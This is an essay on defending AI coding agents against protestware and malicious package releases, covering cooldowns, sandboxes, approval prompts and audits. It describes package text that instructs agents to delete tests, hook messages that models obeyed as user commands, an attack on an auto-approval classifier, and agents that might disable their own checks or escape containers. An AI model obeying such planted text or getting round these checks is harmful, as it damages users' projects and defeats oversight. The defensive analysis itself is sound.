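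Waiting before installing a release protects against a bad one only if somebody notices the problem in time and the warning changes what the installer receives. The registry may remove the version, or the installer's tools may check advisories and reject it. In the table, "stopped" assumes that the installer uses tools that check advisories.

| Release | What happened to it | One day | Three days | Seven days |
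|---|---|---|---|---|
| node-ipc takeover (2026) | Removed within hours | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| colors 1.4.1 | Advisory on 10 January, two days after release | Probably not | Stopped | Stopped |
| node-ipc 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 | Advisory nine days after the first | No | No | Probably not |
| node-ipc 9.2.2 | Stayed on npm | No | No | No |
| es5-ext | No known removal | No | No | No |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | Replaced within four days; removed later | No | No | Doubtful |
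| faker 6.6.6 | Still the current version | No | No | No |

A seven-day wait stops only one more episode than a one-day wait. A one-day wait would have let agents install colors 1.4.1 on the evening of 9 January, when users were already complaining but GitHub hadn't yet published its advisory.

node-ipc 10.1.1 shows how a cooldown can postpone exposure without reducing it. Without a cooldown, a project could have received the file-overwriting versions for about fifteen hours, from late on 7 March until Brandon Nozaki Miller published a clean one. With a seven-day wait, the same fifteen hours would have started late on 14 March, because the clean version had to wait seven days too. The advisory came out on 16 March. Unless npm had already removed the bad versions, which nobody seems to have recorded, the wait would have protected no one in that window who relied on tools for the warning.

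jqwik has the same problem over a longer period. Johannes Link released 1.10.0 on 25 May and had replaced it by 29 May. Under a seven-day cooldown, 1.10.0 would have become available on 1 June and the milder 1.10.1 only around 5 June. For those four days, cautious projects would have received the instruction to delete tests while everyone else got the newer message. An early removal by Sonatype would have prevented this, but Sonatype at first refused to remove the release. Nor could a tool that relied on advisories help while people still disagreed about whether a printed sentence was malicious.

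Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed a rule that might help, which is to skip any version whose maintainer published another one shortly afterwards. They reason that a quick follow-up probably fixed something. The rule would have excluded both destructive versions of node-ipc, and jqwik 1.10.0 as well if "shortly" meant within four days. It would also exclude many harmless releases with small mistakes, but skipping those would matter little.

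A waiting period of any length works poorly against a protest that few people can see. Most users never trigger the protest code in es5-ext and sweetalert2, so a week without complaints is weak evidence that a release has none. Waiting also fails to block faker 6.6.6, which is widely known to be empty but is almost five years old and so passes any cooldown.

### Security fixes and the cost of waiting

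A cooldown delays urgent repairs as well as bad releases. Shigeoka (2025), *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes a one-day wait in December 2025 that blocked a security fix the developer needed at once, until the project added an exception. A cooldown can also block npm's repair command, `npm audit fix`, which keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and reports failure if the fix is too new.

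The right length for a wait depends on two expected losses. For one new release and a wait of d days, they are:

- Loss from a bad release = b × S(d) × B
- Loss from a known flaw = f × r × d × F

Here b is the chance that the release is bad, S(d) is the share of bad releases that still have no effective warning after d days, and B is the harm from installing a bad release. In the second line, f is the chance that the release fixes a known flaw in the project, r is the daily chance that somebody exploits the flaw, and F is the resulting harm. A longer wait reduces the first loss and increases the second.

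Suppose that 1 release in 100,000 is bad and 1 in 100 fixes a flaw that affects the project. Each unfixed flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploitation per day, and either kind of incident costs 100 hours of work. The share of bad releases without a warning falls from 100% at release to 60% after one day, 50% after three and 40% after seven. These numbers are invented, though the shape fits a mixture of takeovers, which scanners tend to catch quickly, and sabotage, which they often don't. For a million releases, the expected losses in hours are:

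| Wait | Bad releases | Known flaws | Total | Total with an exception for fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One day | 600 | 100 | 700 | 604 |
| Three days | 500 | 300 | 800 | 505 |
| Seven days | 400 | 700 | 1,100 | 406 |

With no exceptions to the waiting period, waiting one day is best, and waiting a week is worse than not waiting at all. Each extra day means 100 hours lost to unfixed flaws, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the undetected share by more than ten percentage points, which only the first day does.

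The last column assumes that security fixes skip the wait. The project then spends no extra days with known flaws, but it accepts the full risk of a bad release for the 1% of releases that are fixes. That adds at most six hours, so a one-week wait becomes the best of these choices. The advantage would shrink if attackers learned to disguise bad releases as security fixes, which is a good reason to base the exception on an independent advisory rather than the maintainer's description.

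Several tools already do this. Dependabot opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if an advisory covers the version in the lockfile. Composer lets users skip the wait for a single command by adding the `--no-cooldown` option, as Nesbitt reported in October.

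A manual exception can outlast the urgent fix it was made for. npm's list works by package name, so a project that exempts rowprint to get one fix will also get rowprint's next release on the day it appears, whatever it contains. pnpm lets the user exempt a single version and can delete exceptions that the project no longer uses. Cargo's design has no exception list. Instead, the developer asks for one exact version, and the lockfile records the choice.

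An exception should also be limited to the smallest change that fixes the flaw. An agent that followed Snyk's advice on node-ipc by fetching the newest release would have replaced one protest release with another. Vaughan's instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, avoid this because they call for the lowest version that fixes the flaw and no other changes.

### Newest version or tested version

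YUL, the tool that makes agents use the newest release, does the opposite of a cooldown. Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns keep projects on outdated code longer. They cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues. That figure doesn't show that a few days' delay does much harm, because teams that neglect updates for years probably neglect other things too.

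An agent that runs under both rules can get stuck. If it writes rowprint 1.4.2 on Thursday, YUL blocks the change and specifies 1.4.3 instead. If it then asks for 1.4.3, the cooldown blocks that too. An agent that keeps trying might try to switch off one of the rules.

The two rules mostly address different delays, though. The stale versions in YUL's test were often far more than a few days old. One agent typed version 5.11.4 of a Java testing package when 6.1.3 was available. A check could require the newest release that has completed the cooldown, or the repaired version if an advisory covers the one in use. That would still have caught such mistakes, and it would have kept colors 1.4.1 out during the cooldown. The agent would also still have to look up a version instead of remembering one, which is YUL's most useful feature. For GitHub Actions, YUL already includes an instruction to pin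 the exact code of a release instead of a movable label.

### Who installs first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that a cooldown works only because other people install a release first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited a week, the victims would appear a week later. Paterson also notes that one `pip install` outside a project can bypass the project's cooldown.

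In the discussion that carlana posted under the same title, someone who had written an early post in favour of cooldowns replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a commercial reason to find malware quickly. Scanners found the malicious releases in recent attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, two widely used tools. The attacks also had victims, but the discovery didn't depend on them.

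This is a good reply for takeovers. Socket's scanner flagged the 2026 node-ipc releases in about three minutes, and would have done so even if no customer had installed them. The reply is much weaker for protestware. Users found the loop in colors and the text file from peacenotwar. Ramon Batllet found jqwik's hidden line because Dependabot brought the new version to his project within two days. Under the three-day default that Dependabot adopted in July, he would not have received that version until 28 May at the earliest, and somebody else would have had to find the line. As more people wait to install new versions, finding sabotage depends more on scanners that can recognise it.

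Paterson proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would accept a release but wait some days before distributing it, as the Debian operating system does with packages bound for its testing version. In the meantime, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify all the package's maintainers. Users would not have to configure anything or serve as unwitting testers. A queue would probably have stopped most takeovers, because the real maintainer would have seen an unfamiliar release. A lone protester would ignore the notification, but a public comparison with the previous version would have given readers a fair chance to spot a change as short as jqwik's.

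### Install scripts off by default

npm 12, which blocks install scripts by default, records the ones a project approves in package.json, where a reviewer can see them. It also refuses packages from Git repositories and other web addresses unless the user allows them. pnpm had blocked scripts by default since January 2025, eighteen months earlier, by the registry dates that Robert checked. Bun runs scripts only for packages on a trusted list. Python is less strict, because pip may build a package from source, which can run the package's code. An option called `--only-binary :all:` prevents that, but the user has to choose it.

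When npm 12 blocks a script, the installation still succeeds with a warning, as Gooding (2026) explains in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. A separate setting turns the warning into an error. Without it, the package may fail later because a component was never compiled, and an agent trying to repair the build may approve the script. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* notes that people also tend to click through security prompts when they have a deadline. Approval is more useful if the agent can request it but can't grant it.

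Against protestware, this safeguard does little more than suppress messages such as those from es5-ext and styled-components, because the protest code in colors, node-ipc and jqwik didn't run during installation.

### Separate stages, no credentials, little network

The remaining protection is to limit what the package can reach when it does run. Nesbitt recommends that the agent install packages in an environment that can reach the registry but has no credentials and runs no package code, then build and test the project with no network connection.

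Codex partly does this by default. According to Vaughan, its standard sandbox blocks network access, so installing a package fails until the user allows it. Vaughan suggests allowing network access only for dependency work and having Codex ask before it runs commands. But network access then stays on for the rest of the session, so the project's tests can use it too. Two separate environments would prevent this.

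The effects on the known releases differ a good deal:

- The 2026 node-ipc code would have found no passwords to steal. A network block would have helped only if it covered DNS queries, which the code used to send out its results.
- node-ipc 10.1.1 would have overwritten nothing without a connection, and with one it could have damaged only files inside the sandbox.
- colors would still have looped, but a time limit would have ended the run.
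- jqwik's line would have reached the agent as usual. The agent needs permission to edit tests in order to do its job, so a sandbox wouldn't have stopped it from deleting them.

A recent copy of the project outside the sandbox is enough to recover from the jqwik case. Sharma and colleagues mention a system that takes a snapshot of the files before an agent acts and restores it after a destructive command. They also cite research on how often advanced models escape their containers, so isolation limits damage but does not rule it out.

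Isolation during development also doesn't protect the finished product. An agent can install a package, test it safely and hand over working code, which the company then runs on a server with real passwords and an open network connection. node-ipc 10.1.1 could have passed every test in the sandbox and then overwritten files on a server in Moscow. The server needs its own limits, such as blocking a package that only prints coloured text from reaching the customer database.

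### Package output as data

The software around a model can label text by its source, so that the model can tell a user's request from a line that a test library printed. For package and plugin descriptions, Nesbitt recommends extracting the fields the agent needs and discarding free text before the model sees it. This works for a version number or a licence name but poorly for a failed test, because the agent needs the error message to find the bug.

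YUL's test showed how much it matters how a message is labelled. Its messages told agents to use another version. Claude Code presented them as feedback from a hook, a command the user has set to run at a fixed point in the agent's work. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user, and Opus followed the messages without voicing suspicion. OpenCode returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, which helps explain DeepSeek's suspicions. Developers should keep anything a package has written out of hook messages, because the label can give that text the user's authority.

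Unlike a lockfile or a network block, a label works only if the model follows it. Claude Code did so with jqwik's line, but a subtler message from a maintainer might look like ordinary advice about a failing test. A project can prepare for that by blocking the agent from deleting files it didn't create, or by keeping a backup the agent can't reach.

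## Which decisions still need a person

Several of these safeguards require a person's approval. pnpm's strict mode prompts the user before installing a version that is too new, npm 12 won't run an install script until somebody approves it, and Codex prompts the user before using the network. These safeguards depend on a person reading the request and knowing what to do. Companies and researchers have measured how people handle such requests from coding agents, and the results are mostly discouraging.

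### How approval works now

The oldest approval method is a prompt before each command. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and the user allows or refuses each one. Users can also write an allowlist of commands that run without a prompt. The newest method is automatic approval, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, judges the agent's actions in the user's place. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on the main individual and team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

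Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that, by default, auto mode lets the agent install dependencies already declared in the project's lockfile or manifest (a file such as package.json). It blocks an agent that bypasses a company's own registry for a public one. In March, Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, quoted a more detailed version of the installation rule that didn't cover packages whose names the agent had chosen or manifests it had changed during the session.

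Willison objected that a declared dependency can still have a loose version range. He was writing on the day somebody published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which a project could have received through a permitted install. A permitted install could also bring in a protest release such as rowprint 1.4.3. When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their output. This keeps text like jqwik's away from the classifier, but it also means the classifier has to judge an install without seeing the package's code.

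Codex is stricter because its sandbox blocks the network by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, downloads need approval from the user or, if the user has turned on Auto-review, from a second agent. OpenAI notes that Auto-review covers only actions that would otherwise need approval. Once a package is in the sandbox, the agent can run it there without review. The cloud version of Codex installs a project's packages in a setup phase, then removes the secrets and normally disconnects the network before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent, but an install script run during setup could have access to both the secrets and the network.

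GitHub checks new dependencies later, when an agent prepares a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced that new dependencies would be checked against the GitHub Advisory Database. *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extended the check in June to Claude and Codex agents working in GitHub repositories. The check is on by default, but administrators can choose which checks run (*Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026). Like any advisory check, it would have missed the protest releases of 2022 on the day they came out.

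### Prompts that people approve without reading

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but even careful users would approve most of them because most commands are harmless. To test whether users notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

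Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Developers might look harder at a command that could wipe their own disk. But the share of dangerous commands the testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

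Anthropic's figures from real use are less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain part of the gap.

Many people avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. With Auto-review, only about 3 in 10,000 actions stopped for the user in the deployment they describe, but they warn that it doesn't guarantee security. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720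 attempted attacks on auto mode succeeded. Less than three weeks after the company published that result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported an attack that often worked.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people for approval more often can make them less safe. It predicts that a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day will do worse than one that sends five, because the reviewer will start approving everything. Anthropic's experiment supports this, but it also suggests that fewer prompts won't be enough, since even the fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

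The prompt's contents also have to change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in actual products show only a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Similarly, `npm install rowprint@1.4.3` is accurate but doesn't show the user what is in the release.

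People push back when they have a plan to judge. Claude Code can present one before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Some rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But it does show that they read plans and feel free to say no, which makes a plan a better place to ask about a new package than a prompt to approve a command.

### How much dependency code anyone reviews

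Developers were neglecting to review package code before agents arrived. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 Rust developers, and only 24% said they always or often review the code before adding or updating a package. The others had understandable reasons, mainly that projects have too many dependencies. Many respondents said they skim the changes or read the changelog, and some said they take more care when adding a package than when updating one.

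About half of respondents said that a contributor's reputation often or always affects how carefully they review. Hamer and colleagues recommend that registries award a badge to reputable contributors. This would help against strangers, but it could make sabotage easier to miss when it comes from established maintainers like Marak Squires and Brandon Nozaki Miller, who might both have earned a badge.

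Code review in the maintainers' own projects doesn't make up for this. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) examined 24,610 updates to the most downloaded packages on four registries. Its data collection ended days before Squires emptied faker. The study counted a change as reviewed if there was evidence on GitHub that someone other than its author had checked or accepted it.

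| | Median share of an update's code that was reviewed | Updates with every change reviewed | Updates with no change reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| RubyGems | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| npm | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

The npm figures may be too low, because many npm packages contain generated code that the researchers couldn't trace to a reviewed change. But even among npm updates without untraceable files, the median share of reviewed code was only 6.1%. Imtiaz and Williams also found that maintainers tend to review outsiders' changes but not their own, which are the changes a maintainer would use for sabotage.

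Agents often review code that other agents wrote. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but agents alone had carried out 58% of those reviews. So about 30% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person, though some maintainers may have read the others without leaving a comment.

Human review has a poor record of detecting sabotage. People mostly noticed the sabotage in the 2022 releases only after installing them, while in 2026 an agent helped expose jqwik's hidden line.

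### Sharing the work of an audit

Rust developers have a tool that makes review less work. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* describes cargo-vet, which compares a project's dependencies with a list of audits by the project itself or by organisations it trusts. If a package has no audit on the list, the tool reports the gap and helps the developer do one. An auditor who has approved one version can review just the changes in the next. Projects can also list packages as exceptions and audit them later.

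Mozilla's *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet* reports that Firefox depended on almost 400 outside Rust packages and adopted cargo-vet to enforce audits of new code. Google also publishes its audits, and its *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) advises other projects to check that an audit fits their needs, since code that is acceptable in a development tool may not be acceptable in a browser.

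Requiring an audit works better against protestware than a cooldown does, because a new version waits until somebody has read it, not just for a set number of days. But even large organisations can't audit everything at once. Under Chromium's guidance for ChromeOS, developers who want to add 10,000 or more lines of unaudited code should contact a committee, which can grant a temporary exemption. A small project with no auditors of its own depends on other people's audits of the packages it uses.

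*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can show what a project is taking on trust. The tool gives each assumption about a Rust package a weight, then finds the set of assumptions with the lowest total weight from which the package's safety would follow. In the paper's example, the argument from popularity has a weight of 50, with 30 for assuming that the package has many downloads and 20 for assuming that such packages are safe. Trusting the two developers involved has a weight of 45, so the tool reports that argument instead. The weights are judgements, and the argument would fail if either developer sabotaged the package. But the user can see that safety depends on trusting two named people, and can disagree.

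### Questions that better detection won't answer

Even a scanner that described every release perfectly would report only that jqwik 1.10.1 prints a request for AI agents to stay away, and that es5-ext shows an appeal for peace in Russian time zones. It could not determine whether a company ought to respect that request, or whether a business with Russian customers should ship es5-ext. Those answers depend on what the people responsible value and which risks they will accept. They will also have to explain the choice to customers or colleagues.

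A person can often answer such questions once by setting a rule for the agent to apply. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how the company does this for network access, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. A company could likewise approve a list of packages, or accept protest messages in development tools but not in anything its customers see. The agent would ask only when no rule covers the case.

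Five decisions should go to a person unless such a rule already settles them.

| Decision | What the agent should supply |
|---|---|
| Add a new direct dependency | Why existing code won't do; the exact name and version; how many other packages come with it; how to remove it later |
| Run new code where secrets are present | Which secrets and networks the code could reach; whether the work can be done without them |
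| Use a package whose maintainer forbids AI use | The exact statement and its source; whether it is a licence term or a request; possible replacements |
| Classify an ambiguous protest | What the code does, to whom and when; the lines responsible; whether it has already run |
| Pin, fork or drop a package after sabotage | Affected versions and machines; known flaws in the older version; who maintains any fork; how much code would change |

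Adding a direct dependency ties the project to someone else's decisions for as long as it uses the package. Tests can't show whether this is worthwhile. As Singla and colleagues point out, a change can pass every test and still add a package that duplicates something the project already has. Asking a person first should take little of their time. At the rates Twist and Zhang found, an agent that opened 100 pull requests a month would ask about once on average, or about six times if it worked in C#. If their count is too low, the agent can still limit itself to one question per pull request. It should ask in the plan, before it installs anything.

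Whoever is responsible for a secret should decide whether to risk it. This decision is often unnecessary because the agent can do the work in a sandbox with invented data. It is still needed when the new code can't do its job without the secret, as when somebody tests a payment package against a live account. Anthropic makes auto mode the default but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

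When a maintainer forbids AI use, the agent should first check whether the ban is binding. jqwik's message is only a request, so a user may decline it or honour it out of respect for the maintainer, Johannes Link. An agent that chose without telling its user would be deciding how the user treats another person. If the ban is in the licence, a company may want its lawyer to read it.

An ambiguous protest rarely has to be judged immediately. The agent can stay on the previous version while a person decides, which does little harm unless the new version also fixes an urgent flaw. The agent should report what the new version does without calling it "malware", because whether it is malware is for the person to decide.

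After clear sabotage, the agent can return to the last good version at once. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) says that an agent can already downgrade a compromised package when no repaired version exists, but tells users always to review the result. Choosing whether to pin, fork or drop the package in the long term is harder. An agent can count the places where the project uses the package and draft a replacement, but it can't guarantee that anyone will maintain a fork next year. If no one makes a deliberate choice, the project will probably stay on the old version, since most of the repositories studied after the colors sabotage left their package.json unchanged.

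### A question somebody can answer

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. The agent has to collect it. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a crash, and the agent finds that the new version of rowprint contains both the fix and a protest. It could write:

Whether to accept a package update that contains protestware is a decision for a person, even if the update fixes the bug the agent was asked to fix. Suppose a project uses rowprint 1.4.2, which crashes on empty tables. Version 1.4.3, published on Wednesday, fixes the crash, but it also adds 14 lines that read the computer's time zone and print a message about the war in Ukraine if the zone is Russian. The release notes don't mention them. The agent tells the person this and explains that the new lines (index.js,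 210–223) don't change files or use the network, that 1.4.3 has not run on this machine, and that it hasn't read the new version of padtext that comes with the release. It then offers three options. The project can stay on 1.4.2 and check for empty tables in its own code, which takes four lines and is easy to undo. It can accept 1.4.3, in which case customers in Russian time zones would see the message. Or it can replace rowprint, which it calls in 38 places. The agent recommends the first option and keeps the project on 1.4.2 until the person answers.

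With a bare prompt, the user would have seen only a request to allow `npm install rowprint@1.4.3`. This note takes perhaps a minute to read, and someone who has never heard of rowprint can answer it. In it, the agent cites the lines so that a doubtful reader can check them, and says what it hasn't examined. *an ai skill for skeptical dependency management* (2026) describes instructions for Claude Code that encourage the same honesty by having it check the registry and tell the user when it can't verify a package.

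The note also identifies which option is easy to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends including this information in permission prompts. The note describes the protest in the agent's own words, so the reader can't mistake the maintainer's text for the agent's advice.

A project that wants Claude to ask before adding packages has to say so. According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, though Claude still asks when the user's instructions call for it. A user can type "don't add packages without asking", and auto mode's classifier will treat that as a limit, but Claude Code may lose the message when it condenses a long conversation. A written rule that forces an approval prompt is more dependable. Such rules match the command as written and can miss a package installed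 by a different command, so the project should also check for unexpected changes to package.json and the lockfile.

### What the agent can decide alone

Most package work needs no person at all. Inside a sandbox without secrets, an agent can:

- install exactly what the lockfile records
- use a built-in function or a package the project already has
- refuse a version that has an advisory, is still in its cooldown or comes from a package the agent can't verify
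- prepare and test an update that has finished its cooldown, if every change since the last version has an ordinary explanation
- take the smallest update that fixes a known flaw
- return to the last working version when an update misbehaves, and tell the user afterwards.

A project could reasonably let routine updates merge automatically after these checks. Some sabotage would get through, but a tired reviewer would probably have missed it too, and would have had less attention left for the questions in the table.

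A person should approve changes to the checks themselves, because an agent that can shorten the cooldown, approve an install script or edit the automated build can remove the safeguards that justify trusting its other decisions. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied pull requests in which agents changed both a program and the files that control how it is built and released. Between 43% and 56% of them were merged without human inspection. A project should require a person's approval for any change to those build and release files, however small, and enforce that rule somewhere the agent can't edit.
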